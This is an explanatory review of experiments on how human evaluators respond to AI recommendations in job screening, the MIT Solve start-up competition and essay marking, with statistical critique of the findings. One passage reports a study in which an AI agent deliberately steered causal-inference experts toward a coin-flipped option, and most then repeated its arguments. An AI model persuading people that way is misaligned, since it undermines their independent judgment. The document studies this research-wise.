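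In Ghana, the offer rates in the AI-only group are evidence against penalizing LLM use heavily. At least 43% of LLM users in that group attended the assessment day, compared with 48% of the whole group, so LLM users don't seem to have been much less motivated. But the model gave LLM-written applications about three extra points, and applicants with higher totals tended to do better. LLM users may therefore have done no better than others with the same total, or slightly worse. This would justify removing some of the extra credit for polished prose, which is roughly what the evaluators did, but not grading these essays below equally good human-written ones.

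A more direct test would predict assessment scores in the AI-only group from both the model's total score and applicants' LLM use. With 84 attendees, this test could detect only a large difference.

LLM use is also a crude measure of effort, because someone who spends an hour correcting an LLM's draft may care more about the job than someone who writes a careless paragraph alone. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent one standard deviation longer editing an AI-written draft were 0.29 percentage points more likely to get an offer, a difference equal to about two thirds of the average offer rate for such applications.

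Even if the inference is sound, evaluators will often apply it to the wrong people. The published results of the admissions experiment imply that officers put about 72% of LLM-written essays and 33% of human-written ones on the AI side of the scale. If 30% of essays in a pool are LLM-written and officers judge them as accurately as in the experiment, slightly more than half of the essays they suspect will be human-written. Detectors make fewer such mistakes, but Spies and colleagues advise against using them on individual applicants, partly because they may misclassify the writing of non-native English speakers. Isley and colleagues found no sign of this in their pre-ChatGPT applications, where GPTZero was no more likely to flag international applicants than others.

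## The MIT Solve experiment: recommendations with and without reasons

Evaluators in Ghana overrode the model in most disagreements, but those in a 2024 experiment at MIT Solve followed AI recommendations much more often. Adding written reasons to the recommendations made the MIT Solve evaluators even more willing to reject applications on matters of judgement, but did not appear to improve their decisions.

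MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for start-ups that work on social problems. It received over 2,200 applications in 2024. Screeners reject about half of them, and outside judges then score the rest. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a working paper from August 2024, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested how advice from GPT-4 changes the screeners' decisions.

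### How the experiment worked

The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 submissions to a health equity challenge and recruited 228 screeners. Of these, 72 were experts (20 Solve employees and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates) and 156 were community screeners (113 business undergraduates and 43 members of a programme for low-income students and recent graduates). "Expert" here means someone connected with MIT Solve, not necessarily someone who knows about health.

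A submission must meet five criteria, and screeners reject it if it fails any of them. Solve's staff consider three of the criteria objective and two subjective:

| Criterion | Type |
|---|---|
| 1. The application is complete, appropriate and intelligible | Subjective |
| 2. The solution is at least a prototype | Objective |
| 3. It addresses the challenge question | Objective |
| 4. It is powered by technology | Objective |
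| 5. It is good enough for an outside reviewer to spend time on | Subjective |

The line isn't very sharp, since people can also disagree about whether an idea addresses the question.

GPT-4 assessed each criterion with a separate prompt. Unlike the prompts in Ghana, these included examples of submissions that Solve had passed or failed the year before. For each criterion, the model wrote its reasoning, a rationale of about 200 words, and a percentage for how likely the submission was to meet the criterion. The researchers set the passing threshold at 75% for each criterion because Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions. The model passed 20 of the 48. Lane and colleagues call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and more submissions would have passed with a lower one.

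The experiment compared three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, and the same recommendation with a rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener two of these conditions, the order in which to work in them, and the submissions to read. Screeners judged 5 to 15 submissions in each condition and made 3,002 decisions in total, about 21 per submission in each condition. Spillover is possible here too, since someone who began with the model's strict recommendations may have stayed strict when working without them. The researchers adjusted for whether a condition came first or second, but this doesn't remove habits that screeners picked up from a particular condition.

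Screeners could see the recommendations while they read the submission, and they didn't have to record their own view first. The experiment can therefore only compare decisions on the same submissions with and without advice. The screen showed a countdown of two and a half minutes for each submission. In all three conditions, screeners could open an AI-generated summary of the submission, so even the control group was not strictly human-only.

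The researchers originally planned for about 400 participants and mentioned AI-only evaluation as something to study, but a person made the decision in all three planned conditions. An AI-only group wouldn't have added much, because the model's decisions on the 48 submissions are already known and anyone with an independent assessment of the submissions can check them.

### What the recommendations changed

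Without advice, screeners were much more lenient than the model, passing 68% of submissions compared with its 42%. Assistance made them stricter by 9 percentage points on average. The table shows how often they passed a submission, depending on what the model recommended:

| Model's recommendation | No recommendation | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
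| Fail on objective criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |
| All submissions | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Rationales made a clear difference only when the model failed a submission on subjective criteria. In those cases, screeners followed recommendations with rationales about 12 percentage points more often than those without (p = 0.006). When the model failed a submission on objective criteria, screeners followed recommendations with rationales slightly less often, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69). Experts and community screeners responded to the model's rejections in much the same way.

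One reason could be that screeners can check objective claims. If the model marks a prototype as missing, they can look for one. If it rates an idea as not worth a reviewer's time, they have nothing to look up, and the rationale may be the only argument they have. Other experts have been even more easily swayed on questions without a right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent that favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated its arguments.

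The 12-point result rests on a small number of submissions, even though screeners made 3,002 decisions. The published rates imply that the model failed about 17 submissions on subjective criteria and 11 on objective ones. Every screener in the condition with rationales saw the same rationales for a given submission. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how people responded to those 17 or so sets of rationales, but weaker evidence about rationales in general.

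Lane and colleagues also say that the overall effect of assistance was significantly larger with rationales than without (11.5 points versus 6.5). The test they cite has two degrees of freedom, so it appears to test whether the three conditions differ at all, which is a weaker claim. The two assisted groups differ by about 2.3 standard errors if all decisions are treated as independent, but they aren't fully independent because the same people and submissions appear many times.

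### Mouse clicks

The researchers recorded mouse clicks in three of the four sessions to measure how closely screeners engaged with a submission. When the model failed a submission on objective criteria, screeners with rationales were more likely to override it the more they clicked, compared with the control group. Lane and colleagues take this as early evidence that deeper engagement leads to more scrutiny.

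But for subjective failures, the pattern reversed in the group that saw recommendations without reasons, where more clicking was associated with more rejections. The researchers suggest that these screeners were looking for the reason behind the recommendation and often came to agree with it. These were the only two significant results among six such comparisons.

The direction of cause is also unclear, because screeners chose how much to click. A screener who already disagrees with a rejection may click around for evidence to justify passing the submission. The disagreement would then cause the clicks, and making screeners click more would not make them catch more errors.

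### How the conclusion changed

The first version was mainly about how advice changes decisions, as was a conference version with the same title, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues). In a supplementary analysis, outside judges rated the submissions to test whether the decisions got better. Screeners who received recommendations without reasons selected better submissions than either of the other groups.

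Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, report that AI recommendations improved decision quality over human-only screening, both with and without rationales. Adding rationales increased compliance but did not improve quality further. They also warn that rationales may lead screeners to reject more unconventional submissions with high potential. In their abstract, they write that assisted screeners were 19% more likely to agree with the model, but this must mean percentage points, because agreement was 54% without advice, 73% with a recommendation and 75% with a rationale as well.

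The 2026 version is less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that bare recommendations "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not". Rationales made screeners more likely to follow the model's rejections, including wrong ones, so they turned down substantially more good submissions (false negatives). Bare recommendations beat human-only screening in every version, but recommendations with rationales do so only in some, so that result is much less secure.

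Some accounts of the study make it sound more alarming than it is. Half of the 228 participants were undergraduates on a business course, but Wright describes them all as experienced evaluators. Agreement with the model's recommendations averaged 67% across all three conditions, including the one in which screeners never saw a recommendation. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone, reports this figure as the rate at which evaluators accepted the recommendations.

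Co-author Charles Ayoubi gives the override rates in *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, an ESSEC Knowledge podcast. When the model recommended failing a submission that experts rated highly, screeners overrode it 80% of the time if they saw only the recommendation, but 40% of the time if they also saw the rationale.

This probably describes very few submissions. In the first version, screeners passed about 40% of the 28 submissions the model had failed when they saw no rationale, and about 35% when they saw one. If rationales made little difference to the other rejected submissions, the number k behind Ayoubi's figures follows from

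k × (0.80 − 0.40) = 28 × (0.40 − 0.35), so k = 3.5

With around four submissions, one unusually persuasive rationale could account for much of the drop. There could be more to the drop if rationales made screeners override the model more often elsewhere.

### How good the expert benchmark is

The researchers had experts rate every submission to establish which ones deserved to advance. According to Okoone, the panel in the 2026 version had four members. A screener's decision counts as correct if it matches the panel's verdict.

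This makes it possible to work out roughly what the extra compliance was worth. Rationales led to about five more rejections per 100 decisions than bare recommendations did. Each extra rejection adds a correct decision if the submission was weak and removes one if it was strong:

change in correct decisions = extra weak submissions rejected − extra strong submissions rejected

If the total didn't improve, at least half of the extra rejections must have been of submissions the panel would have advanced. This is a bad result for a first screening stage, because a strong submission rejected there is out of the competition, whereas a judge can still reject a weak one that gets through, after spending some time reading it.

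Four people are a better benchmark than one. If two experts' ratings correlate at r, the reliability of the average of n experts is

reliability = nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If two experts' scores correlated at 0.52, as two evaluators' scores did in Ghana, the average of four experts would have a reliability of 0.81. That is high enough to separate strong submissions from weak ones, but it leaves plenty of doubt about those near the line between advancing and failing. All three conditions used the same submissions, so the panel's errors affect all three and would usually obscure a difference between conditions rather than create one. But when a result depends on a handful of submissions, moving one of them across the line could change it noticeably.

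A more basic problem is that the panel and the screeners may have used different criteria. Screeners had to apply five minimum requirements. An expert could rate a brilliant idea highly even if it had no prototype, but the rules told screeners to reject it. Some of the "wrongful" rejections may therefore have been correct under Solve's criteria. The ratings are also opinions about what will work, and the study didn't follow the start-ups to see which succeeded. Lane and colleagues note that the quality of a creative idea is often hard to judge even after someone has carried it out.

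### Persuasive explanations when the right answer is known

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) avoids the benchmark problem by using questions with known answers. The researchers asked 320 people recruited online to make 20 predictions each. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a few facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw no explanation for the prediction. The others saw one that the researchers had prompted the model to write in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

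Explanations made people follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy didn't change significantly (p = 0.44), and the researchers found no sign that more persuasive explanations lowered it, though they had predicted this. In exploratory analyses, more persuasive explanations may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

The result matches MIT Solve's, even though these participants were not working through a pile of applications and learned after every answer whether they had been right. It is weaker evidence that explanations have no effect on accuracy. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and people follow it on an extra 5% of questions, regardless of whether it is right. Their accuracy then rises by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 percentage points, which an experiment with 80 people in each group could easily miss.

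Whether extra compliance helps therefore depends on how often the model is right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, measured both sides of the trade with 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnoses. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, then

effect of explanations = 4.3a − 4.6(1 − a)

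The gain is positive when a is above about 52%, and it reaches 3.4 points when a is 90%. A rationale that makes people follow advice more often is harmful mainly when the advice is wrong about half the time. The extra rejections at MIT Solve seem to have been wrong roughly that often, so the same compliance with a more accurate model would do less harm.

Some of the evidence that explanations do harm is weaker than it first appeared. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two co-authors in which people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when they saw an explanation, and 37.5% when they saw only the model's confidence as a number. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox". In an August 2026 revision, they reported that the differences in error-catching between their four conditions were not significant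 (p = 0.055), and concluded that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

### Why these screeners followed the model

The override rates from Ghana and MIT Solve aren't directly comparable, because only the Ghana trial recorded what evaluators thought before they saw the advice. But the control group at MIT Solve shows how often screeners would have disagreed with the model without advice. If the advice pushed nobody away from the model's view, the share of these disagreements that it resolved in the model's favour is

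share won over = (agreement with advice − agreement without advice) ÷ (1 − agreement without advice)

For a bare recommendation this is (0.73 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 41%. The table applies the same formula to each direction of advice and compares it with how often evaluators in Ghana adopted the model's grade:

| Disagreement | Ghana | MIT Solve, recommendation alone | MIT Solve, with rationale |
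|---|---|---|---|
| Model was stricter | 55% | 35% | 44% |
| Model was more generous | 13% | 47% | 47% |
| All | 19% | 41% | 46% |

When the model was stricter than they were, evaluators in Ghana adopted its grade at least as often as screeners at MIT Solve followed its rejections. But the model was stricter in only 15% of disagreements in Ghana, compared with about 80% at MIT Solve. If that share had been 80% in Ghana too, and evaluators had responded to stricter and more lenient advice as they did, they would have adopted the model's view in 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 13 = 47% of disagreements. The difference in the direction of the advice is therefore enough to account for the whole gap in the bottom row.

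It also casts some doubt on the idea that screeners at MIT Solve were especially susceptible to advice to reject. Advice to reject changed more decisions than advice to pass, but mostly because screeners working without help disagreed with the model more often about the submissions it rejected. They already passed 78% of the submissions that the model passed, so advice to pass could change only the remaining 22% of decisions, and it changed nearly half of those.

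Evaluators in Ghana and screeners at MIT Solve differed mainly in how they treated generous advice. The evaluators in Ghana had reason to discount GPT-4's high grades, but at MIT Solve it failed most submissions, so a pass meant more. Screeners could have noticed this after a few recommendations. But the same reasoning should have led them to discount the strict model's rejections, many of which they still followed.

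The form of the decision could also explain part of the difference. On a five-point scale, an evaluator who is half convinced by the model's grade can sometimes choose one in between, which counts as an override. A pass-or-fail decision has no middle option, so a screener who is slightly more than half convinced has to accept the model's recommendation.

The order of the screens probably also mattered. Evaluators in Ghana had to commit to a grade before they saw the model's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports that "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before accepting advice, can reduce over-reliance. In interviews after the experiment, several of MIT Solve's screeners also said they wanted to form an opinion before seeing the recommendation, although Lane and colleagues point out that this could take more time and effort.

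The effect of rationales may depend particularly on time pressure. Evaluators in Ghana spent nearly three minutes on a single answer, while screeners at MIT Solve had two and a half minutes for a whole submission. Five rationales of about 200 words each would take around four minutes to read. Decision times were the same in all three conditions, so any time screeners spent on the rationales left them less time for the submission itself.

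Under these conditions, checking a rationale can be as much work as judging the submission from scratch. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which people could check an AI's answer by doing a reading task themselves or by studying the AI's explanation. The two methods were equally hard, and people tended to accept the AI's answer. Rationales also made evaluators in Ghana more likely to follow the AI, though only on answers that applicants had not written with a language model. Rationales might help more if they were short and pointed to the exact sentence in the application that a screener should check.

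### How MIT Solve used the model afterwards

MIT Solve later used a tool that mostly avoids AI-assisted decisions. According to its *Did AI Get It Right?*, the tool passes or fails clear cases itself and sends uncertain ones to a staff member. Staff rejected between 59% and 73% of the uncertain submissions, depending on the challenge.

When staff audited 80 of the tool's own decisions, they agreed with 70 (88%). Agreement in the experiment was only 54%, but the experiment included borderline submissions, which the tool now leaves to people. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed a submission that staff would have failed, which is the less serious mistake at this stage. In the other two, the tool had failed a submission that staff had passed, but on a second look staff agreed with the tool about one of them.

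The tool's reasons were less reliable than its decisions. Even when staff agreed that a submission should fail, they found at least one of the tool's listed reasons wrong 53% of the time. They judged 63% of its written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, and MIT Solve decided it was not yet ready to do so.

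## Marking experiments that test whether people follow good advice and reject bad

When an evaluator in Ghana overrode the model, nobody could tell whether that was a mistake. In experiments on marking students' work, researchers often can tell, because experienced teachers can supply a reference grade for every piece of work. Researchers can then use that grade to check whether the advice was right each time a marker followed or rejected it.

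Suppose a marker and a model disagree about 100 answers. The reference grade matches the model's grade on 50 of them, the marker's initial grade on 30, and neither on 20. The marker then adopts the model's grade on 20 answers, roughly the rate in Ghana. If the model was right about all 20, the marker ends up with 20 more correct grades. If the marker had been right about all 20, there are 20 fewer. Two rates separate these cases:

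useful uptake = answers where the marker switched to the model's correct grade ÷ answers where only the model was right

harmful uptake = answers where the marker gave up a correct grade ÷ answers where only the marker was right

In this example, the number of correct grades changes by 50 × useful uptake − 30 × harmful uptake, ignoring the answers that both got wrong. A marker who adopts a random fifth of the model's grades gains 0.2 × 50 − 0.2 × 30 = 4 correct grades without any ability to tell good advice from bad. So accuracy may improve with assistance simply because the model was the better marker.

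Marking is easier than selecting applicants. A mark describes the work, while an application grade is partly a guess about how someone will do later, so graders who match the reference grades perfectly could still choose the wrong applicants. Small errors anywhere on the scale matter to students, but in selection they matter only near the cut-off. Students also write many of the essays used in marking experiments in exams, where markers have less reason to wonder whether ChatGPT wrote them. Every essay can have a reference grade, so marking avoids the problem of selective labels, where later outcomes are known only for the applicants who were chosen.

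### Novice and experienced markers in Beijing

*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an early study from Beijing, compared human-only, AI-only and AI-assisted marking. Ten trainee teachers who had never graded before and five experienced high school English teachers all marked the same 50 essays. Chinese high school students had written the essays in English for a final exam. Experienced teachers had already scored them from 0 to 20, and the study used those scores as the reference. The researchers don't know how many teachers produced them or how closely those teachers agreed.

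Everyone first marked the essays alone with the standard rubric. They then saw the system's score, its confidence in that score and a written explanation, and could revise their own scores.

The system was a small open model, LLaMA3-8B, that the researchers had trained on other essays from the same collection. One part quickly produces a score and a confidence level. If the confidence is below 0.2, a slower part reasons through the essay and scores it again. Unlike the model in Ghana, this system had learned from the kind of scores that researchers later used to judge it, which seems to have helped a lot. On the full set of test essays, its quadratic weighted kappa with the reference was 0.76, compared with 0.53 for GPT-4 with only a rubric.

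For the 50 essays in the experiment, kappa with the reference was:

| Marker | Alone | With the system's advice | p-value for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices (average of 10) | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Experienced teachers (average of 5) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| System | 0.73 | – | – |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the advice raised novices to expert level, because the remaining gap between assisted novices and unassisted teachers was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). But with so few markers, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 0.15 in the teachers' favour to 0.04 in the novices' favour. The assisted novices would also have been more accurate if they had copied the system's scores.

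The experienced teachers did slightly better with the system than either did alone. This could mean that they knew when to reject its advice, but it could also be an effect of averaging. Averaging the scores of two markers who make different mistakes often gives better scores than either marker's, because some of the mistakes cancel out. Teachers who moved every score halfway towards the system's could therefore have improved without knowing which of its scores were wrong. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have to report revisions separately for essays the system scored well and essays it scored badly. They acknowledge that the question of when unreliable advice misleads markers still needs to be studied.

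The p-value may slightly understate the evidence that the teachers improved. The published p-values match a test that treats the two rounds as if different people had done them. Comparing each teacher's two rounds with each other would normally be more sensitive.

The confidence levels could also help. On essays where the system's confidence was below 0.2, kappa was 0.68 for the teachers, 0.57 for the novices and 0.55 for the slower part of the system. Xiao and colleagues suggest letting the system mark high-confidence essays and sending the rest to people, much as MIT Solve later did. The teachers rated the confidence levels 4.8 out of 5 for helpfulness, slightly above the explanations and the scores. However, all markers saw all three together, so the experiment can't show which improved the marking.

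### The problem with always marking alone first

Every marker in Beijing worked alone first and then with the system, so some of the improvement may not have come from the advice. A trainee who has never graded before will probably have a better idea of what makes a good essay after reading 50 on the same topic. Markers may also grade an essay better on a second reading. The larger gain among novices is as consistent with these effects as with a greater need for advice. The teachers also reported that the system made them more efficient, but they had already read every essay once before using it.

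A control group that marked the essays twice without advice would solve this:

effect of advice = change in accuracy with advice − change in accuracy without advice

The researchers would need to assign markers to the two groups at random. Reversing the order for half of the markers would be less useful, because markers who have seen the system's score for an essay can't easily forget it when they later mark the same essay alone.

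Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) describe the same weakness in their own study, *EduPanel*, which is about teaching videos but tests reliance more directly. Twelve experts scored 12 videos on ten criteria, first alone and then with an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points off, and 26 of these planted errors were clear enough to analyse. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed some of its scores.

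The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent but missed more than half of the errors. They disagreed with 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off.

The experts were rarely misled, though, mainly because they rarely changed their scores at all. They revised 17% of their ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it showed a planted error. Only about a sixth of the revisions on planted errors, around 11 of 312 ratings, moved towards the false score and away from the reference. The AI's score was also wrong for the other 50 or so revisions. Some of these experts probably just changed their minds on a second look, which a control group would measure.

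The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's genuine scores. But the reference scores came from a researcher who had read the AI's comments, which may have biased the comparison in the AI's favour. When Dong and colleagues used reference scores based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement shrank from 0.14 points to between 0.05 and 0.10.

### Does it matter whether the bad advice comes from a machine?

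A group of economists has registered several trials of how teachers respond to AI marking and has published the results of one. In Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 1,339 teachers in Greece each read a student's exercise with five answers and a list of which answers were correct. A first marker had given the exercise 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers saw a version with four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. The other half saw a version with only one correct answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomised whether they described the first marker as a colleague or an AI system.

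Teachers then gave their own mark. The table shows how far it was from the fair one on average:

| First mark | From a colleague | From an AI system | Effect of the AI label, with controls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 instead of 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5 instead of 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the first mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% difference, which is the adjusted effect of 0.30 divided by 1.38. The raw averages differ by 14%. They found no significant difference for lenient marks, but the interval is wide enough to include the full effect estimated for harsh marks.

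The label on the advice mattered less than one might think from Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. If we assume that teachers would have given the fair mark on their own, and that nearly all of their marks fell between the fair mark and 5, their weight on advice is their marks' average distance from the fair mark divided by 3. For harsh marks, the weight was 0.46 when the advice was labelled as a colleague's and 0.53 when it was labelled as an AI's. For lenient marks, it was 0.64 and 0.60. So teachers left about half or more of an obvious error in place under either label.

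They also corrected lenient marks less than harsh ones, whereas evaluators in Ghana were much more willing to lower a grade than to raise it. Perhaps teachers don't like giving a student a mark as low as 2 out of 10, but there is no way to know because everyone in the experiment saw a first mark before marking the exercise.

The researchers argue that teachers accept harsh marks from an AI because they see it as competent. This explanation rests on ratings that teachers gave after marking, and the published account of those ratings is inconsistent. Teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, but the researchers attribute most of the label's effect on harsh marks to a higher opinion of the AI's ability.

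A more important gap is that the first mark was always wrong, so the experiment measures only how well teachers reject bad advice. A teacher who distrusted every first mark would do very well in it but would reject a lot of good advice at work. If the AI label also makes teachers more willing to accept correct marks, it could improve their marking overall.

The original plan had the same gap. Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned in their registration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, to recruit 600 teachers and measure how close their marks were to the first marker's. The published study instead measures the distance from the fair mark. This makes little difference, because the two distances add up to 3 for any mark between 5 and the fair one.

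A later trial, planned in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), should fill the gap. About 1,500 teachers would grade several short pieces of student work. They would see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or an AI grade with some context and a one-sentence rationale. For some pieces, the researchers would vary whether the AI's grade was correct and measure "accuracy-conditioned uptake", or how often teachers accept correct grades and how often they accept incorrect ones. Because some teachers would see no AI grade, the trial could also show whether AI assistance makes marking more accurate overall.

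The registration describes a new random assignment for each piece of work, but also 500 teachers in each group, so it is unclear whether teachers stay in the same group throughout. If they don't, there could be spillover from one piece of work to the next, which would affect how to read the results.

AEA RCT Registry's *Teacher Biases and AI* (2026) describes an even larger trial, in which 3,000 teachers each mark a real handwritten script. A third work without AI, a third can use an ordinary chatbot, and a third can use an assistant that the researchers have trained to be either fair or harsh. The researchers also vary the name on the script to test whether AI advice reduces or increases bias against some students.

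No results from either trial were out by early December 2026, although data collection was due to end in January and July. In August, Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) still described research on whether AI changes teachers' biases as a future project.

### Editing AI feedback in Michigan

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI assistance in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan. The trial involved 354 students and the 11 teaching assistants who commented on their essays, and it measured what students did with the feedback. Students wrote two essays during the term and revised each one after getting comments on a first draft.

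The researchers randomly assigned teaching assistants, together with their classes, to work with or without AI suggestions on the first essay, then swapped the groups for the second. The group without suggestions used an almost identical screen and had the same rubric and collection of comments from earlier years.

The AI tool used GPT-4o to check each essay against about 35 rubric items. For each item, it highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement and drafted a comment. The box for the final comment started empty, so teaching assistants had to insert a suggested comment or write their own.

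The teaching assistants reversed 11.3% of the tool's judgements and kept the rest, which could reflect careful checking or mostly blind acceptance. To test the tool's accuracy, an expert judged every rubric item in 60 essays, and GPT-4o agreed with the expert 84.6% of the time. If the tool was equally accurate across the whole course, about 15% of its judgements were wrong, so the teaching assistants must have left at least a quarter of the mistakes in place. The final judgements would then be about 96% accurate if every reversal was right, and about 73% accurate, worse than the tool alone, if every reversal was wrong.

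The truth is probably closer to the upper end. In interviews, teaching assistants said they formed their own view of each item before checking the tool's, and that its mistakes were easy to spot because it was usually too strict. Assistants reversed about 4.6 judgements per essay on the first assignment and only 0.7 on the second, which had clearer rubric items. Different people used the tool each time, so the drop wasn't caused by the same people getting tired of checking.

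Students who received AI-assisted feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on their final drafts, after adjusting for the first draft, or about two more rubric items met. Lu and colleagues describe this as half a standard deviation. But GPT-4o also scored the drafts, using the same procedure that produced the suggestions. If it wrongly decides that an essay doesn't explain who bears the burden of a tax, a student who adds a needless sentence in response may get a higher score for fixing a problem that never existed. Lu and colleagues point out that the students wrote the essays themselves and that the comments did not contain the answers, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it. A better test would have experts score the revisions without knowing which feedback the students got.

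Students took a test of economics knowledge after each revision, and people who did not know which group each student was in graded it. Scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers think students may have needed more practice with each idea.

It is also unclear which part of the assistance helped. On first drafts, teaching assistants with the tool wrote 10.5 comments on the first assignment and 15.1 on the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 without it. Students may have improved mainly because they got more feedback. Since no group received the tool's comments unedited, the trial can't show whether the teaching assistants' corrections improved the feedback. Lu and colleagues suggest testing this next, partly because the assistance did not save time.

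### Faster mathematics marking in Brussels

Assistance did save time at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 to mark short handwritten tests in two undergraduate courses, as described in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*. The model received a picture of each answer, a worked solution and a detailed marking key, and marked each answer five times. Markers saw all five scores with the model's reasons. The highest score counted unless a marker changed it, because the researchers considered it worse to give a student too few points than too many.

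Six experienced markers took part in the test of time savings. Each marked two questions, with 30 answers per question, both with and without the model's help. For every question, one marker began with the model and another began without it, so practice should affect both methods about equally. Everyone also marked 15 practice answers first. Without the model, they marked scanned answers on a screen, which is probably faster than marking on paper, so the savings over paper marking may be larger.

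Marking with the model took 23.3% less time on average (95% interval 1.1% to 40.5%), though the paper's introduction gives a lower figure of about 16%. Both markers saved roughly a third of their time or more on three of the six questions. On the other three, the average saving was only about 6%, and marking took longer with the model in two of the six marker-question pairs.

It is less clear whether the marks were accurate, because the researchers had no reference grade. Instead, they compared agreement between assisted markers and GPT-5.1 with agreement between two people who marked without it. Kappa between two unassisted people ranged from 0.70 to 0.96, depending on the question. Kappa between an assisted marker and the model was mostly between 0.79 and 0.91, but fell to 0.50 once, on a question where both markers applied a step that wasn't in the key.

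These numbers are biased in the model's favour because the assisted markers had already seen its scores. A marker who accepted every score without reading the answer would be extremely fast and agree with the model perfectly. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues see signs of anchoring, meaning that markers stayed close to the first number they saw. But in about 3% of cases the markers' scores were very far from the model's, so they weren't accepting everything. Planting some false scores, as Dong and colleagues did, would show how many serious errors the markers missed.

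The order of the steps may explain why assistance saved time in Brussels but not in Michigan, and why it slowed grading in Ghana. In Brussels, markers started from a score that they could approve. Teaching assistants in Michigan usually formed their own judgment first, and evaluators in Ghana were required to do so.

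## How well automated scores match human ratings and later outcomes

In most research on automated essay grading, researchers have a model score essays that people have already scored, then measure how well the scores match. A few studies also compare the model's scores with later outcomes. These studies are much cheaper than an experiment like the one in Ghana, so their samples are often larger, but the model's scores don't affect which applicants get a place.

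### Seven personal qualities in college essays

*Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (Lira, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) covers 309,594 students who applied to universities in 2008–09 through the Common Application, a form that many US colleges share. Each student wrote up to 150 words about an activity or a job. The researchers scored these texts with RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that can classify text but can't follow instructions the way ChatGPT does. The model is now out of date, but few other studies connect essay scores with an outcome years later.

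Two of the researchers read batches of essays and defined seven qualities to look for. Five research assistants practised until they agreed closely with one of the researchers, then recorded whether each quality was present in 3,131 essays. Thirty-six admissions officers rated the same essays after much shorter training. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each quality and each group of raters, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matched the ratings as closely as possible.

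The table shows how closely the raters agreed with each other and how strongly the model's scores correlated with their ratings. Agreement between raters is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Quality | Assistants with each other | Model with assistants | Officers with each other | Model with officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial purpose (helping others) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
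| Leadership | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Learning | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Perseverance | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Teamwork | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Goal pursuit | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The model did best on the qualities that human raters agreed on most. Leadership is fairly easy to spot because applicants use words like "captain" or "president", but they can describe a goal or a plan in almost any way.

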